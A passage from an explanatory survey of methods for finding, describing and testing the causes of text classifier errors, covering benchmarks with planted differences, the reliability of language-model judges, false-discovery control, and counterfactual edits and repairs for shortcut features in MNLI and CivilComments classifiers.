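where p̂(y) is the probability that the corrected predictor gives to the right label y, and τ is a fixed tolerance. These are the failures that remain. The language model receives them together with the hypothesis and the current loss, writes a critique, and produces a new correction.

In this loop, the explainer receives the errors that its hypothesis failed to correct, whereas in DISCERN it receives feedback that its sentence matched the wrong texts. For the newspaper, the feedback would be the articles that are still misfiled after the correction, and a hypothesis about club names in headlines could be kept even if it covered only part of a cluster. The method uses training data for the critiques and separate validation data to choose which version to keep, so a correction isn't chosen merely because it fits the cases in the feedback. A hypothesis that reduces the loss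 may still rest on a correlation, but it has to account for the predictor's mistakes.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies a similar idea to single answers. A language model explains its answer, then revises the explanation after feedback, which can be a comment in ordinary language or a list of important words. If the feedback is a list, the model must add any missing words to the explanation, or repeat it unchanged if none are missing.

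*iFlip* (2026) consults the classifier most directly. It asks a language model for the smallest edit to a text that would change the classifier's label to a chosen one, runs the classifier on the edited text, and uses the prediction to guide the next attempt. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier switches back and forth between "neutral" and "contradiction" on nearly identical versions of a sentence pair. A loop that relied on single predictions like these could lead the explainer to pursue meaningless differences. Error rates over a large enough group of texts are steadier.

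## Tests in which the right description is known

Nobody knows the right description of a real failing cluster in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a plausible one is right. Researchers can instead test a method on problems whose answers they already know. Some take texts that people have labelled, hide the labels, and see whether the method's descriptions match them. Others plant a difference for the method to find. In the newspaper example, the editor could deliberately label training articles about the business side of sport as Sport, so that the classifier learns the mistake, and then check whether the explainer's sentence mentions it.

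These tests measure how often a method finds the right description, which can't be measured from match rates alone. But someone still has to decide whether "is about a sports team" is close enough to "is about sports", and the scores depend heavily on that decision.

### Labelled groups of texts

Zhong and colleagues tested their 2022 system on 54 binary classification tasks. People had already written short descriptions of the positive class, such as "is against feminism" or "asks about a location". The system received the positive and negative texts as two sets and returned five descriptions of the difference.

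The researchers compared each of the system's descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had written it. They used four grades: the same meaning, close but different, correlated but different in meaning (such as an earthquake and people who need shelter), and unrelated. Only the best of the five descriptions counted for each task.

| Version of the system | Same meaning | Close | Total out of 54 |
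|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned explainer with 13 billion parameters, no evaluator | 4 | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| The same explainer, with the evaluator ranking its candidates | 11 | 6 | 17 (31%) |
| The same, after fine-tuning the explainer | 22 | 11 | 33 (61%) |
| Fine-tuned explainer with 175 billion parameters, with the evaluator | 31 | 10 | 41 (76%) |

Each of the three steps produced a statistically significant increase (p < 0.01). The evaluator alone added 13 tasks, so the untuned explainer must often have generated good descriptions that it could not separate from bad ones.

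To check whether fine-tuning helped only because the explainer memorised the 302 descriptions it was trained on, the researchers tested an explainer that could return only those descriptions. It came close to the right description on 10 of the 54 tasks, compared with 33 for the fine-tuned explainer of the same size.

The 76% is a generous measure in one way, because a developer without an answer key can't tell which of the five descriptions is right. When only the top-ranked description counts, the best version came close to the known description on 32 tasks (59%) and got the meaning right on 13 (24%).

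It is also harsh because it can count an accurate description as a miss. Two of the six complete misses by the system's best version came from SUBJ, a dataset that several research groups had used to test whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two classes as film reviews and plot summaries. When Zhong and colleagues reread the paper that introduced SUBJ, they found that its creators had taken one class from review snippets and the other from plot summaries, so the system's descriptions were more accurate than the answer key. Other misses were real errors. For example, the system's best description of questions that ask about an entity was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

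A method that describes labelled classes well might do worse on a classifier's errors. Nearly every text in a labelled class has the property that defines the class, whereas a classifier's errors are usually of several kinds.

### A planted difference and a distraction

SYND5, the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues built for D5, makes the planted difference less obvious. It has 300 problems, each with two small sets of texts that GPT-4 and Claude wrote to specification. The sets differ in two ways. For example, the first set may be all in English and the second all in French, while 60%, 80% or 100% of the first is about sport and the same share of the second is about art. The stated goal in this example is to find out how the sets differ in topic, so "is sports-related" is right and "is in English" is wrong, although the difference in language is easier to see.

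D5 returned one description per problem, and Claude 1.3 judged whether it meant the same as the reference. In the versions without an evaluator, D5 returned one of the explainer's candidates at random.

| Explainer | Goal and evaluator | Evaluator only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

With the evaluator, stating the goal raised GPT-4's accuracy from 15% to 27%. Part of this gain comes from clarifying the question, because without a stated goal, "is in English" is a valid answer.

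A developer looking for the cause of errors usually can't state such a goal, since the cause could be the topic, tone or length of the texts. The topic of a cluster can then act as the distraction, as the language does in SYND5. The figures without a goal are probably the better guide to how well D5 would find the causes of errors.

All of these scores are low, partly because the marking is strict. The judge's instructions include "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as an example of topics that are related but not equivalent, and many of the planted topics are that specific. When Zhong and colleagues also accepted related answers, GPT-4's score with the goal and evaluator rose from 27% to 53%. Under the strict rule with text-davinci-003 as the judge, it was 23%. Adding both the goal and the evaluator improved scores under every marking scheme, so the comparison between versions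 is more reliable than any single score.

The researchers also made a version of the benchmark from real New York Times articles, in which the sets differ in topic and location. GPT-4 found the planted difference in 55% of these problems when it had both the goal and the evaluator, and in 28% when it had only the evaluator. The real articles were easier than the synthetic texts, possibly because the news topics are broad, such as politics and the arts.

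### Planted and annotated errors in images

SYND5 contains planted differences between sets of texts but involves no classifier. Image researchers have planted errors in classifiers. Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this purpose, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier learns to rely on the background and fails on two known slices, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

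*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on slices of this kind. One, Domino, represents images and text in a shared embedding space and fits a statistical model that sorts the images into groups. In the SliceLens method, a language model proposes descriptions of possible failures, such as "bicycle obscured by a person", and a second model that can read images judges how well each description fits. The paper scores each method by precision at 10, the share of the method's ten top-ranked images that belong to the known slice.

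| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) | NICO++ (three settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.27 |
| SliceLens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.69 |

Domino is almost perfect on the two simpler datasets, but on NICO++, where objects and settings are linked in more complex ways, only about a quarter of its top images are correct. Testing a method only on Waterbirds would therefore make it look much better than it is.

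SliceLens's prompts include hints about the right descriptions. The prompt for Waterbirds says that the dataset's creators cut out the birds and moved them to different backgrounds, which nearly reveals the answer. The prompt for NICO++ lists the six contexts in which the objects appear, including grass, rock and dim lighting. A developer looking for an unknown error would not have such a list.

Zhang and colleagues also built FeSD, a benchmark based on errors that real models make. They ran several models that detect or outline objects on about 12,000 images. Experts studied the errors and defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to each. On the object-detection slices, SliceLens had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.31 for the better of two earlier methods, which the researchers had to adapt to the task.

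These errors are natural, but the benchmark is simpler than real use because the researchers replaced every error outside the 42 slices with the correct answer. Every remaining error therefore has an expert's description. In the newspaper example, they would correct the fifty misfiled articles unrelated to sport business and leave only the thirty errors that involve it.

Precision at 10 is calculated from the images a method retrieves, so it doesn't directly test the wording of a description. Zhang and colleagues tested the wording separately. SliceLens proposed 102 descriptions, which covered 90% of the expert slices, and 74% of the descriptions were related to some expert slice. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed the descriptions and judged which were related, so it may have favoured its own output.

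For text classifiers, the closest equivalent is the set of tests by Hua and colleagues, in which half of the texts were errors that shared a known feature. These tests score which texts a method groups together, but not how it describes them. Menon and Srivastava cite this benchmark, but they compare DISCERN with a similar keyword method only by retraining the classifier. There may be a benchmark that plants errors in a text classifier and scores the descriptions of them, but neither DISCERN nor D5 has a published score on one, so it is unknown how often DISCERN would correctly describe a planted error.

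### How reliable the judges are

Most of these scores, and all of DISCERN's match rates, rely on a language model to decide whether a statement is true of a text or means the same as another statement. Menon and Srivastava chose DISCERN's evaluator for its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, which they used in place of human judges. They justify this by saying that GPT-4's judgements agree well with people's, and cite a paper about training language models on human preferences. Preferring one of two answers is a different task from deciding whether a description fits a text, so good agreement on the first doesn't guarantee it on the second.

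Agreement can also look high for uninteresting reasons. If a description is true of 10% of the texts, an evaluator that always answers no will agree with a perfect judge 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both judges answered at random with their usual frequencies. The evaluator that always answers no has pₒ = pₑ = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

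*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how far off a judge can be. It studies language models solving maths problems in eleven languages rather than text classifiers, but it uses a model to sort failures into named categories. In Compositional Collapse, the solver identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In Reasoning Drift, the early steps are right and a later one starts a chain of mistakes. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each category separately, and a fixed series of tests then assigned each failure the first category that applied.

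Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence for more than one category, so their labels depended on the order of the tests. Collapse was the most common category in all twelve models when its test came first, and Drift was the most common in eleven when its test came first. Across all orders, the share of failures labelled Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

The same thing could happen to a developer who counts errors by description. Suppose that 30 of the newspaper's 80 misfiled articles are about sport business, 24 are very short, and 12 are both. If the developer checks for sport business first and counts each article only once, there are 30 articles about sport business and 12 short ones, so the main problem seems to be sport. If the developer checks length first, there are 24 short articles and 18 about sport business, so the main problem seems to be length. DISCERN avoids this because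 it checks each description separately and lets a text match several.

Beesetty also asked native speakers to judge 179 of the solutions. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.932) but hardly at all on whether a failure was a Collapse (κ = 0.093). A second group of native speakers agreed fairly well with the first on Collapse (κ = 0.659), so the category was clear enough for people to use. Claude disagreed with them mostly because it had been given different instructions. When it received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

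This is encouraging for the use of language models as judges, but it also means that a good result with one prompt doesn't carry over to a prompt with different wording. DISCERN's evaluator prompt is a few lines long, and the natural way to test it would be to compare the evaluator's judgments with those of people who had read the same lines.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty translations rather than from judging. Claude found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did, but only 1.17 times as often once Beesetty excluded one pair of problems. The Bengali and Chinese translations of those problems lacked an essential clause, so the problems the solvers worked on did not match the answer key. Similarly, some of the apparent failures that d'Eon and colleagues found were mislabelled reviews.

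Language models sometimes judge descriptions better than people do. When Zhong and colleagues had several kinds of raters score how relevant D5's descriptions were, the rank correlation with the researchers' own scores was 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for crowd workers.

### Clusters that fail by chance

Even a perfect judge would not help if the cluster has no systematic error in the first place. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of all texts wrong, and an algorithm sorts the texts into clusters of 20. In an ordinary cluster, one with no special problem, each text has a 20% chance of being an error. The probability of at least k errors among n texts is

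P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) · 0.2ʲ · 0.8ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

A cluster of 20 should contain four errors on average, so it exceeds the base error rate if it contains five or more. Out of 100 ordinary clusters, about 37 will do so by chance, and about three will have eight or more errors, an error rate of at least 40%.

| Texts per cluster | Ordinary clusters above 20%, out of 100 | Ordinary clusters at 40% or more, out of 100 |
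|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 12 |
| 20 | 37 | 3 |
| 60 | 42 | 0.03 |

Extreme error rates are much rarer in larger clusters, but rates slightly above average are no less common. A rule like DISCERN's, which keeps every cluster whose error rate is above the base rate, will therefore keep many ordinary clusters whatever their size.

The later steps of the method don't remove lucky clusters. The algorithm grouped the texts in such a cluster by similarity, so the explainer can describe them accurately. The description can also pass the match-rate test, which doesn't take errors into account. The developer then has an accurate description of texts on which the classifier has no systematic error.

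Looking at the worst clusters first makes this more likely. Among 100 ordinary clusters of 20 examples, there is about a 63% chance that at least one has an error rate of 45% or more.

### New texts and false discoveries

The simplest protection is to recheck the error rate on texts that weren't used to find the cluster. Suppose there are 100 ordinary clusters and five bad ones with a true error rate of 50%, and the developer keeps those with at least eight errors in 20 texts. About three ordinary clusters and four bad ones will pass. If the developer then applies the same rule to 20 new texts from each of these seven, nearly four bad clusters should remain, and the expected number of ordinary ones drops to about 0.1. This requires labelling about 140 more texts, and it occasionally rejects a bad cluster.

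A significance test can do part of the same work, as long as it allows for the number of clusters. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, choose a tolerable rate q, and find the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) · q.

The k findings with the smallest p-values count as discoveries.

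In the earlier example of 100 clusters of 20 texts, let q = 0.05 and suppose that five clusters have 11 errors each (p = 0.0006), one has 10 (p = 0.0026), three have 8 (p = 0.032), and the rest have fewer. The limit for the sixth-smallest p-value is 6/100 × 0.05 = 0.003, so the cluster with 10 errors passes. The limit for the ninth is 0.0045, so the three clusters with 8 errors fail, although each would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level.

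In the D5 experiments, Zhong and colleagues applied this procedure with q = 0.10 to 21 descriptions that they had people check, and 13 passed. On average, about one of the 13 should be false. But they had picked the 21 by hand from 3,296, partly because these seemed likely to give small p-values, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares a language model with a modified version of it, such as one that has had further training, and describes how the two behave differently. The paper combines held-out texts, false-discovery control and a test with a known answer.

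1. Group prompts by subject and have both models respond to each prompt.
2. Set aside some of the prompts in each group. Give the explainer about 20 pairs of responses from the others and ask for one description of the difference.
3. Show the evaluator this description and a response to one of the held-out prompts, without revealing which model wrote it. The evaluator gives a score from 0 to 100 for which model the response seems to come from.
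4. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the descriptions with q = 0.05.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona and left the other copy alone. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each, and looked at the descriptions from the 35 groups of prompts about other personas. A language model judged whether these descriptions named the planted persona, and its judgements agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. In every run, at least one description named the persona, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a description.

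Nearly all the descriptions passed the statistical test, including those that did not name the persona. The researchers measured how well each description separated the two models by its AUC, the probability that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Descriptions that named the persona averaged 0.96, and those that missed it still averaged 0.90, usually because they named a related but less specific trait. So passing a strict test on new data is good evidence that a difference exists, but the description of it can still be inaccurate.

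The method also found few differences in a case where there were probably few to find. Pope and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. None of the 135 descriptions based on prompts about personality and values passed. With an uncorrected cut-off of 5%, about seven would be expected to pass by chance if the models behaved identically. On prompts asking for factual completions, an average of 10 out of 50 descriptions passed, but with a mean AUC of only 0.59. These descriptions suggest that the modified model gives vaguer and less accurate completions. Comparing two copies of the same model would be a stricter check for false alarms.

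A similar procedure would suit text classifiers. The developer would write each description using one half of the data, find the matching texts in the other half, and test whether their error rate is above the base rate. This would remove most clusters whose high error rate is due to chance, but not descriptions that match texts with a truly high error rate and get the cause wrong.

### Why planted errors may be easier to name

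The person who plants an error usually starts with a written description, so a short, accurate one is guaranteed to exist. Pope and colleagues specified the model's persona in words, and the SYND5 texts came from instructions like "Write a rap about a sports team recruiting athletes in French". A natural error may have no such description. It may need several conditions at once, or depend on something that readers notice but can't easily put into words. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their 2022 paper.

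Planted differences also tend to be large. The mean AUC was 0.94 for the personas, but between 0.58 and 0.74 for the real modifications that Pope and colleagues studied. When the difference is weaker, fewer of the explainer's sample texts will show it. But D5 did better on real news articles than on synthetic texts, so artificial problems aren't always easier.

Natural errors that researchers have already explained are a useful compromise. When Zhong and colleagues gave their 2022 system the contradictions and entailments from MNLI, it produced the description "contains a negative statement", the known shortcut in that dataset. But errors that people already understand are probably the more obvious ones, and GPT-3's training data may have included discussion of this one.

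Statistical checks can also favour the wrong descriptions. Pope and colleagues note that their method rewards descriptions that combine many clues, because a longer list makes it easier to tell the models apart. One of their descriptions mentions narrative asides, contradictory claims, step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits and transparency. When researchers plant the difference themselves, they know which clue matters. For a natural error, a developer would have to change one feature at a time and see whether the classifier's output changes.

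## Tests of whether the classifier uses the feature described

In the newspaper example, the classifier misfiled the thirty articles about sport business whose headlines name a club and got the other twenty right. Suppose 28 of the thirty also contain the word "season", as in "last season's accounts", but only one of the twenty does. The editor has two descriptions, "The headline names a sports club" and "The article mentions a season", and both separate the errors from the correct predictions almost perfectly. New articles from the same newsroom would probably show the same pattern, so testing the descriptions on held-out texts wouldn't show which feature misleads the classifier.

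Changing one feature at a time might show which one the classifier uses. The editor replaces "last season" with "last year", and the classifier still gives the label Sport an average probability of 0.8. She then replaces the club's name in each headline with "local company", and the probability falls to 0.3. The articles still belong under Business, so the likely cause of the errors is the club names rather than the phrase "last season", even though the description about seasons fits the texts.

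A small rewrite like this, which removes one feature and leaves the correct label unchanged, is a counterfactual edit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for surface features that go with a particular label in the training data, then makes such edits automatically to test whether the classifier uses those features as shortcuts. DISCERN, which Srivastava also co-wrote, looks for clusters of errors instead.

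### Proposing and filtering rules

The main experiment uses sentence pairs from the inference dataset MNLI. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, it writes a short description and a one-line Python rule that returns true or false for any pair. For instance, the rule for "negation words in hypothesis" searches the hypothesis for 21 words, including "no", "never" and "don't".

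GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, which UNMASK reduced to ten:

1. Remove patterns with nearly identical descriptions, which left 395.
2. Run each rule on the pairs that suggested it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the results match the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules. This left 301.
3. Merge rules that have similar descriptions and match mostly the same pairs, which left 172.
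4. Test whether each rule is associated with a label, using 70% of the pairs and controlling the false discovery rate. Repeat the test on the other 30%, and keep only the associations that hold both times.
5. Rank the remaining rules by the strength of the association, how much of the label they cover and how well they predict it. Keep the top ten.

The measure of association is the odds ratio. For negation in the hypothesis, the rates that Ravuru and Srivastava report correspond to roughly these counts among 1,500 pairs:

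| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation in the hypothesis | 342 | 861 |

With negation, the odds of contradiction are 158 to 139, or about 1.14. Without it they are 342 to 861, or about 0.40. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

(158 / 139) / (342 / 861) ≈ 2.86.

A value of 1 means no association, and UNMASK requires at least 1.5. But these counts describe the dataset, so they would be the same for any classifier, including one that ignored negation.

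UNMASK therefore tests the classifier next on pairs that have the feature but a different correct label, such as neutral pairs with a negated hypothesis. It checks whether the classifier predicts contradiction for these pairs unusually often. All ten features passed this check on both networks that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, BERT and RoBERTa. Another feature that often occurs with the one being tested could produce the same result, so they still needed the edits.

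### One edit worked through

GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the feature, and the rule confirms that the feature is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without being shown the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

In the only edit that Ravuru and Srivastava print, the original premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal can take the pagoda form, and that "all" the towers of one style are Hindu and "all" the white stupas are Buddhist. In the hypothesis, neither kind of temple can be a pagoda because "no one" knows how to build them. The correct label is contradiction. GPT-4o deleted "all" from the premise and changed the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot" use the pagoda form because the style is "unknown". The two sentences still contradict each other.

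The effect of an edit is the paired probability shift,

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where y is the label associated with the feature. If BERT gave contradiction a probability of 0.90 for the original temple pair and 0.78 for the edited one, the shift would be −0.12, or −12 percentage points. (These two probabilities are invented.) Because the calculation compares each text with its own edited version, differences in topic or difficulty between texts cancel out. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

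The temple edit removes four of the ten features at once, because GPT-4o is instructed to remove as many as it can. Any shift is therefore the effect of the whole edit. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this, and add that an edit can't hold every other property of the text fixed. They treat the average shift as an upper limit on a single feature's contribution.

The edit's effect may not be an upper limit on how much BERT relies on negation in general, as opposed to the listed words. The edited hypothesis is still negative because it contains "cannot", but the rule lists "can't" and not "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. If BERT reacts to "cannot" as it does to "no", the edit will have little effect even though BERT relies heavily on negation.

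### Which features the classifiers used

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean shift, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
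| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "All", "no" or similar in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
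| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

In the last three rows, "then" separates words in the premise from words in the hypothesis. The shifts are presumably for BERT, since RoBERTa's were under three points on the three features that only BERT used.

The edits confirmed that BERT uses nine of the ten features and RoBERTa uses six, and the results were the same in all three training runs. The confirmed features include word overlap and negation, which are known shortcuts that GPT-4o's training data may have described.

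RoBERTa's results are the best evidence that a correlation in the data doesn't establish that a classifier relies on the feature. BERT and RoBERTa both learned from MNLI and received the same edited pairs. Removing the feature that combines words like "there" and "is" with "no" or "none" clearly affected BERT (p = 0.0025) but not RoBERTa (p = 0.91). The feature's odds ratio of 5.39 describes the training data, so it can't show this difference between the networks.

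Ravuru and Srivastava put more emphasis on the feature with the highest odds ratio, which neither network appeared to use, though the evidence for this is weaker. The mean shift of −7.4 points is larger than two of the shifts they confirmed for BERT, but it comes from only 27 distinct pairs. A test that small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time, so it is fairer to say that use of the feature was not confirmed than that the networks don't use it. The odds ratio is also unreliable, because the reported rates imply that only about six of the 1,500 validation pairs had the feature, five of them contradictions.

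The confirmed features are also uncertain, because some edits may have changed the correct label. One reviewer checked 50 of the edited inference pairs and judged that 45 had kept their label. The other five were borderline, such as one where "never" became "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 40 points each time, the average shift would be −4 points even without a shortcut. The confirmed shifts are larger than that, and RoBERTa, the more accurate network on MNLI, should also have reacted to changed labels. Changed labels therefore probably explain part of the effect at most.

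Word overlap is harder to remove with a small edit. Words like "the" count as shared words, so GPT-4o may have to rewrite much of a pair to leave only two in common. The overlap features also have the three largest shifts, and it is hard to tell how much of those shifts comes from the overlap itself.

*RATE* (2024) demonstrates this problem with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. A language model changed the sentiment of each text and then changed it back. The scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have altered other things. One remedy is to compare texts rewritten once with texts rewritten twice, since both then contain the unintended changes that rewriting tends to introduce.

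Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead specify in advance how the concepts in a text depend on each other. If they change a job applicant's experience, the change carries through to everything that depends on it before a language model writes the new CV. They used the pairs of original and changed texts to assess many concept-based methods of explaining five models, and found substantial room for improvement.

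### Sentiment words and toxic comments

To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. It found ten features in each, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Only five of the SST-2 features and eight of the IMDB features occurred often enough to test. The edits confirmed none of them, and the average shifts were −0.3 points for SST-2 and −0.7 points for IMDB.

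Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because reviewers use such words to express their opinions, so the words correlate with the label for a good reason. That explains why the words aren't shortcuts, but a classifier that judges sentiment presumably has to use them. A likelier reason for the tiny shifts is that the edited review still expresses the same opinion in other words. The result is good evidence that BERT doesn't depend on any one of these word lists, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores them. It also comes from a single training run.

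Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature. A classifier should ignore some features altogether, such as the punctuation of a review. Others, such as negation, affect the label in a way that depends on context, and even a person has to use them. So BERT's fault is that its probability of contradiction drops when the negation is removed but the contradiction remains, not that it uses negation at all.

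The third dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labeled toxic or neutral. It also records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Christian, Muslim, Black or LGBT. Six of UNMASK's ten features contained identity words. Together they covered all of the eight identities except "male" and "female", although GPT-4o never saw the identity labels.

The edits confirmed all ten features for both networks, and the shifts were much larger than on MNLI. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of the toxic label by about 49 points. But the same edits could also remove insults, so this figure is weak evidence of the effect of identity words alone. In a stricter test, GPT-4o removed one feature and kept the others. For BERT, all the features except interjections still passed.

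The largest shift, −67 points, was for derogatory terms like "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. Confirming a feature therefore shows that the classifier depends on it, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

### Repairs for inference classifiers

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set, HANS, for classifiers that treat overlap between two sentences as a sign of entailment. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither entails the other. In other HANS pairs, the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it.

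Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT got more than 97% of the entailment pairs right. On the pairs without entailment, its accuracy was 9.5% for general word overlap, 1.4% for repeated stretches and 5.3% for grammatical units. Its overall accuracy was 52.4%, little better than that of a classifier that always answers "entailment".

They tried to repair it with product-of-experts training. This adds a small model that sees only whether each confirmed feature is present. During training, the two models make a joint prediction:

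p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) · p_features(y | x).

If the small model already predicts the correct label confidently, the main model gains little by predicting it too, so it learns mostly from pairs on which the shortcuts fail. The developer discards the small model after training.

The best version also gave extra weight to rare combinations of feature and label. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, to 65.0%, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. Accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailment pair rose to 55%, 19% and 35%, so BERT still misclassified most of the non-entailment pairs with repeated stretches or grammatical units. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%.

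These are improvements on a test designed to expose the shortcut, but most of the gain doesn't require UNMASK. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the plain version of the training with features from three simpler sources: the ten words most strongly associated with a label, the same list after UNMASK's statistical filter, and GPT-4o's unfiltered suggestions. All three reached about 60.5% on HANS, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK. The simpler sources had only one training run each, and UNMASK's results varied widely between its three runs. On the pairs with general word overlap, UNMASK's accuracy ranged from 37% to 75%, while the simpler sources all scored about 40%.

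### Repairs for toxicity classifiers

On CivilComments, the measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group of texts where it does worst. There are 16 groups, because each of the eight identities has one group for the toxic comments that mention it and one for the neutral comments that mention it.

The repair that worked best here was a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives too much weight to the shortcuts, so the developer retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. People normally have to label the groups, but Ravuru and Srivastava's rules group the comments automatically by whether they have a given feature and whether they are toxic.

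| Source of the groups | BERT's worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No repair | 58.97% ± 1.32 |
| Words associated with a label | 64.80% ± 6.91 |
| The same words, after statistical filtering | 68.19% ± 0.85 |
| GPT-4o's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.10% ± 4.21 |
| UNMASK, all ten features | 70.67% ± 2.79 |
| UNMASK, nine features that passed the stricter test | 71.84% ± 1.94 |

The original study of last-layer retraining used hand-labelled groups and raised its BERT from 55.6% to 70.1%, a gain of 14.5 points, compared with 12.9 points here with automatic groups. By this comparison, automatic groups did about as well as hand-labelled ones, which is useful in practice because a developer could apply the method to comments that nobody has labelled by identity.

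It is less clear whether the causal tests helped. Dropping the feature that failed the stricter test improved BERT's accuracy by 1.17 points, less than the variation between training runs, and RoBERTa did no better without it. UNMASK's advantage over word statistics seems to come mainly from better candidates. The ten words that were statistically most associated with a label were all insults and included none of the identities.

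Under product-of-experts training, the order reversed, with a worst-group accuracy of 65.96% for UNMASK's features and 69.34% for the simple word list. The classifier trained with UNMASK's features wrongly flagged fewer neutral comments about each of the eight identities but missed more toxic comments about each. Averaged over the 16 groups, the two methods' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. Worst-group accuracy does not show this trade-off between false flags and missed abuse, and which error matters more depends on how a website uses the classifier.

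Better worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier has stopped using the shortcut, either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that a classifier can still be susceptible to spurious correlations after its last layer is retrained.

A repair aimed at a known cause can also reduce a classifier's dependence on it without improving accuracy. On MNLI, last-layer retraining reduced the average size of BERT's probability shifts by 62%, so BERT depended much less on the confirmed features. Yet it did no better on HANS, and its accuracy on neutral pairs with negation fell from 62% to 38%.

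### Exact rules and flexible sentences

Running a rule on CivilComments' 269,000 training comments takes almost no compute. A language model would have to read every comment and would make mistakes even on mechanical features. When Ravuru and Srivastava compared language models with programs on ten simple features, Qwen3-32B matched the programs 93.9% of the time. For conditions with several parts, the match rate was 84.8% for Qwen3-32B and 58.2% for Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller model.

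But a rule can express only what a program can compute from the text. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and meaning among the things that UNMASK can't detect. A rule can check whether a headline contains one of 200 club names, but not whether the article is about the business side of sport. A sentence can describe that property, but then the test depends on an evaluator.

A feature's description can be inaccurate even when the feature is defined by an exact rule. Ravuru and Srivastava describe one MNLI feature as "contradictory absolutes" in the premise and hypothesis. A pair matches the rule if one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" and the other contains none of these words. The premise "The shop opened" and the hypothesis "The shop never opened" therefore match, although the premise contains no absolute term.

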